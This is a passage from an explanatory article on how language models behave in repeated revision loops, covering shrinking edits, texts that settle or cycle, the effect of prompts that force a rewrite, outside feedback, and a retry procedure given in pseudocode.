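For the default temperature, Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the average size of the edits:

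Δ<sub>*t*</sub> ≈ *A*e<sup>−*kt*</sup> + *c*, with *A* = 0.0585, *k* = 0.923 and *c* = 0.0070

Here Δ<sub>*t*</sub> is the normalised edit distance between version *t* and the next one, so *t* = 0 is the first revision. The constant *c* is a floor that the curve approaches but doesn't go below. *A* is how far above that floor the curve starts. The rate *k* sets how fast this excess disappears: each round leaves e<sup>−0.923</sup>, or about 40%, of the previous round's excess. The curve gives these values:

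| Round | Average change | Edits in a 1,500-character abstract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 98 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 45 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 24 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 16 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 13 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 11 |

The curve fits the averages closely (*R*² = 0.990, where 1 is a perfect fit). But it has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only ten points, and many other falling curves would probably fit about as well. It also describes the group rather than any single abstract. If 60% of the abstracts still changing stopped in each round, the average would fall at the same rate even if each abstract's edits stayed the same size until it stopped.

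In the tenth and last round at the default temperature, the measured change averaged 0.55%, slightly below the fitted floor. GPT-5.5 left 28 of the 50 abstracts unchanged in that round and changed the other 22 by an average of about 1.25%, or 19 characters in a 1,500-character abstract.

Code shows a similar pattern. Hess put 221 short pieces of Java through five rounds of revision for readability, using three different prompts. The early revisions made large changes, and then the code stabilized. Prompts that asked specifically for better names or comments affected the kinds of edits but did not change this overall pattern.

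### Why one unchanged round is not the end

At temperature 0, the four abstracts that changed in the last round had all come back unchanged in an earlier round. The same happened to three of the 15 abstracts from 2020 that Wu and colleagues used for comparison. A strictly deterministic model would have kept returning them unchanged. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, note that hardware can also introduce variation. The changes at temperature 0 were tiny, averaging about 0.4% for the four abstracts, or six characters in 1,500.

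With ordinary sampling, a text can stay the same for many rounds and then change. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini repeatedly translate a sentence into French and back at temperature 0.7. "Elizabeth read Darcy's letter with a mix of emotions" appeared in the first round and came back unchanged in the next nine. In round 11, "mix" became "mixture". A model with a 10% chance of changing a text in each round would leave it unchanged for nine rounds in a row 39% of the time (0.9<sup>9</sup>).

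These late changes are mostly trivial and matter little to someone polishing an abstract, but they matter more to software that treats one unchanged round as proof that the model will make no more changes.

### Did the abstracts improve?

Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the temperature-0 abstracts. It scored each version from 1 to 5:

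| | Original | First revision | Tenth revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Scientific style | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Technical fidelity | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Unnecessary change (lower is better) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Gemini picked the tenth revision all ten times. A judge choosing at random would do that only about once in 59,000 attempts, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. But Gemini may be biased towards the kind of prose GPT-5.5 writes, or towards whichever version it is shown last. Wu and colleagues do not mention varying the order.

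The scores also fit poorly with the edit distances. Most of the editing happened in the first round, but the judge's scores rose more in the later rounds, by 0.8 points against 0.3 for conciseness and 0.9 against 0.6 for style. A few small cuts may have made a large difference. If so, Wu and colleagues' proposal to stop once the changes stay small would lose much of the benefit, because the changes had typically fallen below 2% by the second or third round. If not, the judge's scores are unreliable. Either way, the top marks don't support both the quality claim and the stopping rule.

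The perfect scores for technical fidelity are weak evidence of whether a loop removes errors. The prompt required GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim, method, result and number, so a wrong number in the original should have survived all ten rounds. The abstracts also came from published papers and had no known faults. The experiment shows that a good text can settle quickly and probably end up a little better, at least as judged by another model. Testing for premature convergence requires texts with known mistakes.

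### Loops that settle on a wrong answer

DeVilling included tasks with right and wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all small models from 2024, produced 144 sequences of ten rounds each, with 36 sequences each for arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. In half of the sequences, the model saw only its previous answer and an instruction to improve or correct it without adding new information.

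In these sequences, the average change fell from 0.193 in rounds 1 and 2 to 0.087 in rounds 6 and 7. DeVilling calls the pattern the "mirror loop". Accuracy did not improve, although DeVilling gives no figures for it.

Wrong answers persisted as the models' edits got smaller. DeVilling uses this finding, in the paper and in a LessWrong post, *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, to answer the objection that the shrinking edits could be harmless because the models were only settling on a standard phrasing. If the models were approaching the right form of an answer, DeVilling argues, accuracy should have risen.

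This reply shows that the models were not converging on the truth, but they may still have been converging on standard phrasing. A model can settle on a standard phrasing of a wrong answer as easily as of a right one. The reply also rests on only 36 sequences, because explanation and reflection tasks have no answer key.

In DeVilling's runs, the outputs stayed about the same length, so shorter text did not cause the fall in edit distance. The pattern also remained after DeVilling excluded cases where no improvement was possible. But all the runs used temperature 0.7, and the instruction not to add new information may have discouraged substantial corrections.

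The paper's broader argument is that a model with no new evidence can only reword what it has already written. This is often right for questions about the world, since a model can't find out when the newsletter's survey ended by rereading the paragraph. The argument is too strong for arithmetic, where the question contains everything needed to find the answer and a second calculation can expose a mistake. Kumar and colleagues' trained model corrected some of its own mathematics without outside information. In the LessWrong post, DeVilling accepts that models can correct themselves when they have contact with something outside the text, but maintains that reflection without it predictably stalls. DeVilling also notes that the larger models of the time were not tested.

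### Copies after the first round

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 on 5,500 examples from professional designers who had improved machine-made app layouts, then had it revise its own layouts for three rounds. The text of the layouts mostly stopped changing, and a separate measure of quality shows that it stopped too early.

The measure of quality was FID, which compares image features across a set of layouts with those of the designers' finished work. Lower scores are better. The starting layouts scored 47.2, and the designers' finished layouts scored 6.5.

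| What the model saw | Identical, round 1 | Identical, round 2 | Identical, round 3 | FID, round 1 | FID, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest layout | 3.4% | 61.1% | 91.0% | 23.2 | 22.6 |
| Original and latest layouts | 3.0% | 76.3% | 93.4% | 22.3 | 22.2 |
| All layouts so far, temperature 0 | 0.5% | 64.6% | 81.3% | 23.2 | 23.9 |
| All layouts so far, temperature 1 | 0.5% | 57.0% | 71.6% | 22.4 | 23.3 |
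| All layouts so far, temperature 2 | 0.5% | 24.0% | 26.4% | 18.4 | 19.0 |

The first round roughly halved the distance from the designers' work, as measured by FID. After that, the model mostly returned its input unchanged, though much of the distance remained. FID describes a whole set of layouts, so we can't tell from it whether any particular layout was unfinished, but a score above 22 means that many probably were.

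Training may explain the sudden halt. Li and colleagues trained most versions of the model to produce the designer's final layout in a single step, so the first round already outputs the model's best approximation of a finished design. That would leave little for later rounds to change.

Raising the temperature to 2 made identical layouts much rarer and improved the first round's score by almost five points, but later rounds brought no further improvement. The copying was therefore a sign that the model had run out of useful edits, and the added randomness did not produce new ones.

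### What outside help changes

In the other half of DeVilling's sequences, the model received one outside check in round 3, such as a calculation, a looked-up fact or the result of running its code. The average change rose 28%, from 0.148 in round 2 to 0.190 in round 4. DeVilling takes this as evidence that contact with something outside the text restarts revision, and reports that the text kept changing in later rounds.

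DeVilling does not report whether accuracy rose after the check, though, so the larger edits may not have been corrections. A model that receives a new fact can add it to an answer that was already right. Inserting an irrelevant fact of the same length into some sequences would have shown how much of the rebound came from new text alone.

Li and colleagues measured layout quality by FID score, where lower is better. When the model received one intermediate edit by a human designer in the first round, its score was 17.1 instead of 23.2. The model then revised alone for two rounds without further improvement, and the score rose to 18.0 and then 18.3. Giving the model a whole set of the designer's edits lowered the score to 10.5.

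*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do better with feedback in every round. The tasks had requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a set of words that must appear. After each failed draft, the program listed every remaining violation. For length, it gave the current and target word counts and the number of words to add or remove. Each of 19 models had up to eight revisions on each of 1,440 tasks.

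The best current models rarely got stuck. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with a fully correct text in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. Among smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, Qwen3 32B 56.0% and Qwen3 1.7B 17.4%. These figures include drafts that were correct from the start.

When models failed, they often returned an exact copy of an earlier draft, even though they had just received feedback on what was wrong with it. This result doesn't depend on a judge's taste, so it is premature convergence in its clearest form. Models were also much less likely to recover once they had repeated a draft. Task difficulty may explain part of this link, since hard tasks would cause both repetition and failure.

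Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same starting texts to test whether weak drafts were the cause. On drafts by GLM-4 9B, a small Chinese model, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM itself 8.3%, so most of the drafts could be repaired. Whether a text is a fixed point depends on the model and prompt, and another model may easily improve the same text.

Jiang and colleagues also removed the earlier conversation but kept the current draft and the feedback. This changed how often models stopped repeating themselves, but it did not reliably increase the share of correct texts. Like the higher temperature Li and colleagues used, it affected the repetition more than its cause.

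### Texts that alternate between two versions

A loop can also stall while every round visibly changes the text, because the model keeps returning to earlier versions. Wang and colleagues found such cycles when they had eight models repeatedly paraphrase a thousand English sentences. On their scale, where 1 means the text alternates perfectly between two versions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and GPT-4o scored 0.81. Llama 3 70B scored lowest, at 0.60.

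One of their longer examples is a paragraph in praise of Australia. From the third version to the seventh, the opening sentence alternates between "promoting fair compensation" and "advocating for fair pay". The original also said that goods from around the world "are made right here on our shores". The first paraphrase mistakenly changed this to say that such products are available in Australia, and no later version restored the original claim.

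Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because paraphrasing is reversible, meaning that if text B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text, in both directions. Over successive rounds, each new version became easier to predict from the previous one, and the previous version became almost as easy to predict from the new one.

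The loop may alternate between two versions, instead of settling on one, because the model is asked for a paraphrase. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, so returning the text unchanged would fail the task. Returning the previous version meets the requirement, and that version is already in wording the model tends to produce. If the prompt didn't require a change, the model might instead reach a fixed point, a text that it returns unchanged.

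Wang and colleagues tried several ways to break the cycle:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing one of four prompts at random each round | Cycle remained |
| Alternating among four models | Cycle remained |
| Raising the temperature from 0.6 to as high as 1.5 | More variation, but cycle remained |
| Asking for varied vocabulary and sentence structure | Score fell from 0.80 to 0.67 |
| Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms each round | Score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 |
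| Inserting or deleting words, 5% of the text | Score fell from 0.77 to 0.66 |
| Swapping words, 5% of the text | Score fell from 0.77 to 0.62 |

Temperatures above 1.5 produced nonsense. The detailed request for variety helped somewhat, but a score of 0.67 still means versions two rounds apart differed by only 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. The cycle also persisted when the model changed, which suggests that these models share many preferences about wording. Jiang and colleagues' result with GLM's drafts differs because one model there was much better at making the requested correction.

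Part of the effect comes from how Wang and colleagues selected the paraphrases. In each round they generated ten and kept the most probable one, which favours familiar wording. Keeping one at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Keeping the least probable one weakened it more, but the text drifted further from the original.

Loops repeat themselves less under ordinary sampling, which adds some randomness. Geng and colleagues found that loops without randomness soon settled into one sentence or a short cycle, but at temperature 0.7, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different versions of a sentence in 50 rounds, depending on the source of the text. When they extended the test to 500 rounds, 66% to 76% of the loops were still producing new sentences in the last 50.

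More variety did not make the text better. Over 50 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B turned "We begin with a prologue" into a 36-word sentence about essential background information, a solid foundation and events that unfold logically, none of which the original mentions. A rule that ends revision only when the text stops changing would have let the model keep padding.

Repetition also depends on the length of the text. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased whole paragraphs, it rarely repeated a full paragraph exactly, but it returned some short sentences, such as "I don't think so.", unchanged in all 50 rounds. Comparing only whole documents can therefore suggest steady revision even when some sentences have never changed and any faults in them remain.

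More randomness can even widen a model's vocabulary while narrowing its content. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let models talk freely with one another for hundreds of rounds. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, about 36 times as large, but the average distance in meaning from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Open conversation is a different task from revision, but here too, counting new words can overstate how much new content there is.

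### Telling a finished text from a stalled one

When a model returns a text unchanged for several rounds, another round with the same model and prompt will probably do little. The amount of change in each round doesn't show whether the text still has faults, because it can be the same whether the text is finished or the model has stalled. Judging whether faults remain requires a check outside the revision loop.

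For code, word counts and arithmetic, the simplest approach is to run the check after every round and judge each revision by the result rather than by how much the text changed. If the text stops changing while the check still fails, the revision process has stalled. The next step is to change something substantial, such as the model or the information it receives, because raising the temperature or clearing the conversation did not reliably help in these experiments.

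Most prose has no such check, but a user can measure how well the model detects a particular kind of fault by inserting one into each of several sound texts and counting how many the model repairs. Suppose a newsletter has an even chance of containing a contradiction between dates, and the model never alters a sound passage. An unchanged newsletter then has a 9% chance of containing a contradiction if the model repairs 90% of them, and a 41% chance if it repairs 30%. At temperature 0, a second unchanged round barely lowers these figures, because the model repeats almost the same computation on the same input.

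Giving the model new information is a better test of whether a text is finished than asking for another revision. If the user supplies the organiser's records, which show that the survey ended in June, and the model then corrects the newsletter, the revisions had stalled before the text was finished. What the model corrected is more informative than how much it changed, because even a finished text will grow when someone supplies another fact.

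The last version is not always the best. Shrivastava had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write and revise answers to 60 questions for up to six rounds. Ending the revisions once the meaning stopped changing used 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But the best draft for each question scored an average of 0.115 higher than the final one on a scale from 0 to 1, and it typically came from the second or third round.

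That gain is probably an overestimate, because the same noisy scores were used to choose the best draft and to measure its advantage. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest score would produce an apparent gain of about 0.115 by chance. A fairer test would use one set of scores to choose the draft and another to measure its gain. Anyone running a revision loop can do this on a small scale by saving every version, including the original, and asking a reader who hasn't seen the earlier scores to compare them.

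## Do prompts that demand a rewrite work?

A prompt that demands a rewrite usually gets a changed text, but the change may not fix anything. A model can obey "do not return this unchanged" by replacing one word with a synonym. In experiments that compared instructions, telling the model what was wrong or what kind of change was wanted generally helped more than insisting on a rewrite, though some faults remained even then.

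### Five kinds of instruction

| Instruction | Example for the newsletter paragraph | Easiest way to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a change | "Rewrite this paragraph. Do not return it unchanged." | Change any word |
| Assert a fault | "This paragraph contains mistakes. Correct them." | "Correct" something that was fine |
| Set an amount | "Change about 20% of this paragraph." | Reword a sound sentence |
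| Name what to change | "Correct the verb after 'most of them' and check the number of months." | Make those corrections |
| Re-prompt after a copy | "Your reply was identical to my text. Try again." | Change any word |

A prompt that demands a change, asserts a fault, or specifies a nonzero amount of change is a forced-rewrite prompt, because it rules out the answer that the text is already fine. A prompt that names a specific problem can leave that answer open. If the prompt names a problem with a verb, for example, the model can reply that the verb is already correct.

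A model that hasn't found the fault can still follow every instruction in the table except the one that names the fault. A target for how much to change can also require needless edits. Fully repairing the newsletter paragraph takes eight character edits, about 5% of the text, so a model told to change 20% has to make about 22 more edits to words that had no faults.

### Fifty ways to ask for a change

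The largest test of wording comes from evolutionary programming, in which software repeatedly alters a program and keeps the better versions. A language model can make these alterations, called mutations. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) accepted every valid mutation instead of selecting the better ones. Their results therefore show what a model does when the only instruction is to keep changing a program.

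The programs controlled a simulated agent on a grid, in a small language with actions such as "move forward" and conditions such as "is there a wall to the left". Each prompt contained the rules of the language, the current program and one line asking for a change. ChatGPT wrote 50 versions of that line by paraphrasing "Produce a mutated program". Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, then applied each version 300 times in a row to each of three starting programs of different sizes, at temperature 1, for a total of 150 chains.

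Gurkan and colleagues counted the distinct programs and structures in each chain. A structure is a program with its details blanked out, so replacing "left" with "right" makes a new program but not a new structure. Gemini produced fewer than 100 distinct programs in 71% of the chains and fewer than 20 structures in 87%. A conventional method that replaces a random part of the program with random code averaged about 270 programs and 143 structures, which shows that the language allowed far more variety.

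To see how much of this was chance, they ran 30 more chains for each of four wordings, all from the medium-sized starting program:

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct structures | Chains with an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 | 29 of 30 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 | None |
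| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 | 7 of 30 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 | None |

The last column is inferred, because Gurkan and colleagues report cycles rather than exact copies. A cycle is a series of mutations that leads back to an earlier program, so a one-step cycle means the model returned its input. With the exploratory wording, the shortest cycle in a chain averaged 1.03 steps (standard deviation 0.18), which fits 29 chains with a shortest cycle of one step and one chain with a shortest cycle of two.

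The wording that produced the most variety still produced at least one exact copy in nearly every chain. The copies can't have been very common, though, because an average chain returned to an earlier program in only about 32 of its 300 mutations, and that number includes returns to programs from many steps back.

Some of these copies may have come from the error handling. When Gemini wrote an invalid program, it received a second prompt to fix that program, but the prompt didn't include the previous valid one. If the "exploratory" change had added an instruction that doesn't exist in the language, deleting it could restore the previous program exactly. Gurkan and colleagues don't test this.

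When the prompt asked for "a small mutation", Gemini never returned its input unchanged in 9,000 mutations. But it returned to an earlier program about 249 times per chain by making changes and later undoing them.

#### Which words made a difference

Gurkan and colleagues found the effect of wording hard to predict. Five prompts that asked for slight, minor or small changes each produced only four distinct programs from the small starting program, while one that asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" produced 41. Asking for a variant that "introduces a change to the existing structure" produced 28, and asking for an alternative version "with structural changes" produced 124.

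In their full results, only five of the 50 wordings produced more than 90 distinct programs from all three starting programs, and all five asked for exploratory, creative or structural change. Simply demanding a difference worked poorly. "Produce a modified program that differs from the original" led to 14, 13 and 146 distinct programs. As with paraphrasing, a model can satisfy that instruction by alternating between two versions.

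Some of the differences between wordings are noise, because the main test ran each combination only once. In that test, the exploratory wording produced 162 programs from the medium starting program, far below its average of 269 over the 30 later chains. The starting program also mattered. The five wordings that produced only four programs from the small starting program produced between 155 and 241 from the large one, which has more details to swap. Even from the large program, they produced no more than seven structures.

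The choice of model made at least as large a difference. Gurkan and colleagues tried seven models with the four wordings in the table. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs and a single structure in 300 mutations. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 301 different programs, counting the starting one, so its most varied chain had no repeats.

Models that varied their output most with one wording generally also varied it most with the others. The two models tested both with and without reasoning varied their output more with reasoning. These comparisons rest on one chain per model and wording, and none of the seven models is a current frontier model. GPT-5 Mini without reasoning also needed a higher retry limit to finish its chains, and the corrections may have added some variety.

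The programs had no task to perform or faults to fix, so useful changes counted the same as pointless ones. The experiment shows that a prompt's wording can greatly increase variety, but not that the extra variety improves a text.

### Pleading with the model

When GPT-4 Turbo began replacing code with placeholders in late 2023, users shared prompts that used begging, bribes or guilt to get it to write out the full code. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that scores got worse when the developers added such a prompt to Aider, a tool for editing code with language models. The prompt said that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and feared "truncated code trauma".

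Changing the output format helped much more. At first, GPT-4 Turbo wrote each edit as two blocks, one with the old lines and one with their replacements. It scored 20% and left placeholder comments in 12 tasks. Aider then switched to unified diffs, which mark removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. The score rose to 61%, and the number of tasks with placeholders fell to 4. The emotional prompt lowered the score in both formats.

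These results are now dated, and they concern elided outputs rather than no-op outputs. Diffs may have helped because they leave little unchanged code to abbreviate. Asking for diffs may not reduce no-op outputs, since Yang and colleagues' direct prompts also asked for them and still produced many empty patches.

### Asking for a set amount of change

A user who finds that "rewrite this" changes too little or too much might ask the model to change a specific percentage of the text. Yin, Kononova and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models*, tested whether models comply with such requests. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both now old models, to change 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the code in programs that search for the best solution to a mathematical problem.

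The simplest prompt was a request for an improvement with the added instruction "Make sure that you only change x% of the code." Longer versions described the percentage as mandatory, prohibited changing more or less than that, and included an example. The longest also gave the number of lines in the program and the number the model could change.

GPT-3.5-turbo made large changes whatever the target, and the more explicit prompts didn't help. GPT-4o came closer to the target, and more explicit prompts improved its accuracy, especially for targets of 10% or less. Among the hand-written prompts, the one with the line count worked best for GPT-4o. A model has to estimate how much it is changing while it writes, and a number of lines is probably easier to follow than a percentage.

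Yin and colleagues scored compliance with this formula, where lower is better:

error = (1/(*N* − 1)) × Σ log²(*x*<sub>*j*</sub> / *x*), summed from *j* = 2 to *N*

Here *x* is the requested share, *x*<sub>*j*</sub> is the share that the model changed in program *j*, and *N* is the number of programs. Changing twice as much as requested and changing half as much count as equally bad. If the model changes nothing, the ratio is zero, which has no logarithm. The formula therefore can't score an exact copy, which is the output that a minimum amount of change should prevent.

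They also tested whether amount targets lead to better programs. For each revision, they randomly chose how many lines to change, from one line to half the program, with the probability of choosing *α* lines proportional to 1/*α*<sup>1.5</sup>. In a 100-line program, this gives a 43% chance of a one-line change and a 14% chance of a change to more than ten lines. The occasional large change can help escape a dead end.

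When the search used GPT-4o, it improved faster with the best hand-written prompt than with the original instruction, "Either refine or redesign to improve the algorithm". A ChatGPT-written prompt specifying how much to change did no better than the original, and with GPT-3.5-turbo, both the hand-written and ChatGPT-written prompts did slightly worse. Each comparison used only five runs. The search also tested every revision and kept it only if it beat the previous version, so poor changes did little harm, but someone who asks a model to change 20% of a newsletter has no such test to filter out bad revisions.

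### Saying that the text is wrong

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang et al.) compared the bare feedback "The answer is wrong!" with explanations of the fault. GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, wrote the most detailed explanations.

Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from 2025, eventually solved 22 of 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, when it received explanations, and 14 when it received only the bare assertion. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5% with explanations and 85.9% without. Two other Llama models solved eight and ten more AIME problems with explanations than without.

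Telling Maverick only that its answer was wrong did not reliably make it choose a different one. GPQA questions have just four options, yet about 14% of them remained unsolved after ten attempts with this prompt.

Explanations did not fully solve the problem either. Jiang and colleagues estimated the score each model would reach if it used all the good feedback it received. After ten attempts, even the best models were 15 to 25 percentage points below that level on the AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. Raising the temperature a little each round made the answers more varied but barely more accurate.

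The feedback also couldn't make up for a skill the models lacked. In one task, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers under the rules of base 16, and none got more than 20% right after ten attempts. The feedback on that task was less reliable, but the models still scored lower than it should have allowed.

This setting favoured prompts that assert a fault, because the program retried only wrong answers. The assertion was therefore always true, and the scores could not fall. Kumar and colleagues used their prompt on both right and wrong answers, and their untrained model spoiled more answers than it corrected.

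The even vaguer hint "Wait" helped in Tsui's tests, but there the models could already recognise many of the errors.

### Saying what to change

Everyday requests for revision are often as vague as "make it better". Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, compared such requests with more specific ones over 12 turns (a first answer and 11 revisions). They used 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, data-science code and difficult mathematics. The four models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, all now old.

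The vague prompts told the model to improve the text, make it better or refine it. The specific prompts asked for more novel or more practical ideas, faster or more readable code, and either more detail on each mathematical step or an alternative method.

For ideas, the specific prompts mostly had the intended effect. Repeated requests for practicality brought Claude Sonnet 4's ideas to nearly perfect scores for feasibility and clarity by the eighth turn. Requests for novelty raised originality in the early turns but made the ideas less feasible over time. The prompt "Refine" kept the ideas close to the original.

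The novelty prompt worked much less well on Llama 3.1 8B. By the last turn, Llama's text was more than 16 times as long as its first version, but fewer than 9% of its two- and three-word phrases were new, compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama changed its text when asked, but mainly by repeating phrases it had already used.

In mathematics, the prompts produced very different results for Llama:

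| Request | Correct answers after 12 turns |
|---|---|
| Elaborate on each step | About 82% |
| Make it better | About 44% |
| Improve it | About 34% |
| Use an alternative method | 22% or less |
| Refine it | 16% or less |

The request for an alternative method was specific but did worse than two of the vague requests. Asking for more detail on each step may work because it makes the model go back through the calculation, where it can find the mistake.

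But the size of the gain is hard to believe. Llama averaged 6.9% correct at first and ended above Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, which reached 76% with the same prompt. A Gemini model marked the answers against the reference solutions, and it may have scored long, detailed answers too high. An automatic comparison of the final answers would show whether it did.

For code, no prompt reliably preserved correctness. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90% of the tasks on the first turn of the runs that asked for speed, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. The experiment's design probably contributed, because after the first turn the models saw only their latest output, not the original task, and couldn't check what the code was supposed to do. In an ordinary chat, the task would usually still be in the context.

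The paper also gives two versions of its vague prompts. They begin by telling the model that its work "can be better" in the main text, but that it "is good" in the appendix. The experiment therefore can't show whether criticism or praise leads to more or better revision.

A narrower experiment, in Rong He's *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), tested whether showing a model its exact failure helps it revise. Small models revised their own written instructions after getting a question wrong. Qwen3-4B fixed the chosen failure 20 percentage points more often when it saw that failure than when it saw a different one of the same kind. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points, which could have been chance. Fixing the failure did not reliably improve accuracy on new questions.

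The other interventions that led to more substantial edits also gave the model information. Yang and colleagues provided a list of outdated names and where they occurred, and DeVilling added an outside check. For the newsletter, the equivalent is telling the model that "the survey ended in May", which supports changing "four" to "three" and leaving "May" alone.

None of these experiments compared the quality of a model's revisions of the same prose under a forced-rewrite prompt and a neutral one. Javaji and colleagues' experiment with ideas comes closest, but all its prompts asked for some kind of change.

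A proper trial would test two prompts on texts with known faults and texts without any. One prompt might be "Revise this text if it needs revision", and the other "Rewrite this text and do not return it unchanged". The trial would report the fix rate and the break rate for each. Detecting a rise in the fix rate from 60% to 70% would take about 350 faulty texts per prompt, at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, but probably fewer if both prompts revised the same texts.

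### Checking the output and trying again

Software can detect an unchanged output and ask again, so the first prompt doesn't have to forbid one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. One of these rewrites added a check for empty patches, which works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task, and the check lists the files it changed.
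2. The check rejects the patch if it is empty or changes only test files.
3. The program restores the original code and starts a new conversation, with a note about why earlier attempts failed.
4. It stops after three attempts.

Starting a new conversation keeps the failed attempt out of the context, where the model might otherwise copy it. But the check accepts any change to a source file, even an added comment. It also can't accept the answer that the code is already correct. Ruling out that answer makes sense for a benchmark in which every task needs a change, but not for general editing.

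Zhang and colleagues' best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for their first agent. The best agent combined many changes, so the result doesn't show how much the check contributed.

Rong He's analysis of the system's logs gives some evidence. The system sometimes chose an agent at random from those that often produced empty patches and told it to "solve empty patches" in its next rewrite. Among the rewritten agents that worked and completed at least 50 tasks, the share of empty patches fell by an average of 10.3 percentage points with this goal and 1.7 without it.

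That comparison leaves out the rewrites that broke the agent. When every attempt is counted, 8 of 25 with the goal led to a working agent with fewer empty patches, compared with 22 of 101 without it. After adjustment for which agents could receive the goal, the difference was 10 percentage points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21).

Reducing the number of empty patches also does not necessarily increase the number of solved tasks. The system's designers had written several goals of this kind. Rewrites that used one of them raised the benchmark score by an average of 0.34 points, about the same as the 0.33 points from rewrites based on the system's own diagnosis of a failed task.

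Other systems reject outputs that are too similar to earlier ones. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) use a language model to improve programs over many rounds. They use embeddings to compare each new program with earlier ones, and if the similarity exceeds 0.95, a second model judges whether the difference is meaningful. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reuses this judge's prompt, which lists new algorithms, structures and features as meaningful differences and includes an instruction to ignore trivial ones.

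Lange and colleagues tested the filter on a geometry problem, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Rejecting near-duplicates worked much better than accepting every proposal, and adding the judge improved results only slightly more. Near-duplicates waste test runs on that problem, but a user who asks for an edit may want exactly that kind of small change, and a similarity limit of 0.95 could reject most good proofreading.

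How much a retry helps depends on why the model returned the text unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 produced empty patches for 34% of Yang and colleagues' projects when given the raw release notes. If each attempt were independent, three in a row would be empty about 4% of the time, but if the same misunderstanding caused every empty patch, the rate would stay at 34% however many times the program retried. Adding the results of a failed check to the next prompt gives the model new information that could change its answer.

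The loop below does that. It also lets the model reply that nothing needs changing, but accepts this reply only if the checks find no faults. The function `test` returns a list of faults, which should include anything from the source that the revision lost or altered by mistake.

```
revise(source, request, test, limit = 3):

    if a test exists:
        faults ← test(source)
        if faults is empty:
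            return source, "already satisfies the request"
    else:
        faults ← unknown

    best ← source
    fewest ← faults
    seen ← [source]
    note ← faults, if known

    repeat at most limit times:
        start a new conversation
        reply ← model(source, request, note), where the model may
                answer "NO CHANGE NEEDED" and give a reason

        if reply is "NO CHANGE NEEDED":
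            if faults are unknown:
                return source, the model's reason
            note ← "The text still has these faults: " + faults
            continue

        text ← reply without its opener, code fences or list of changes

        if text is in seen:
            note ← "The last reply repeated an earlier version.
                    Fix a specific fault, or answer NO CHANGE NEEDED."
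                    + faults, if known
            continue

        add text to seen

        if faults are unknown:
            return text, "changed but not checked"

        remaining ← test(text)
        if remaining is empty:
            return text, "repaired"
        if remaining has fewer faults than fewest:
            best ← text
            fewest ← remaining
        note ← "The last attempt had these faults: " + remaining

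    return best, "not fully repaired; needs a person"
```

The loop rejects only exact repeats, because a small change may be a complete repair. It keeps the best version rather than the last, as does *AutoCodeRover* (2024), a system for repairing software. *AutoCodeRover* also stops after three attempts by default, though it retries when a patch has the wrong format or invalid syntax, not when the patch is empty. Three is a reasonable limit because most of the gains in the *Feedback Friction* experiments came early, but neither repair system's paper compares it with other limits.

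Suppose a user runs the loop on the newsletter paragraph with a test that checks the verb and compares the number of months with the organiser's records. The model first returns the paragraph unchanged, so the second prompt lists both faults. The model then corrects the verb but still writes "four months", so the third prompt lists that error. If the model now writes "three", the loop returns the repaired paragraph; otherwise, it returns the version with the corrected verb and a warning that a fault remains.

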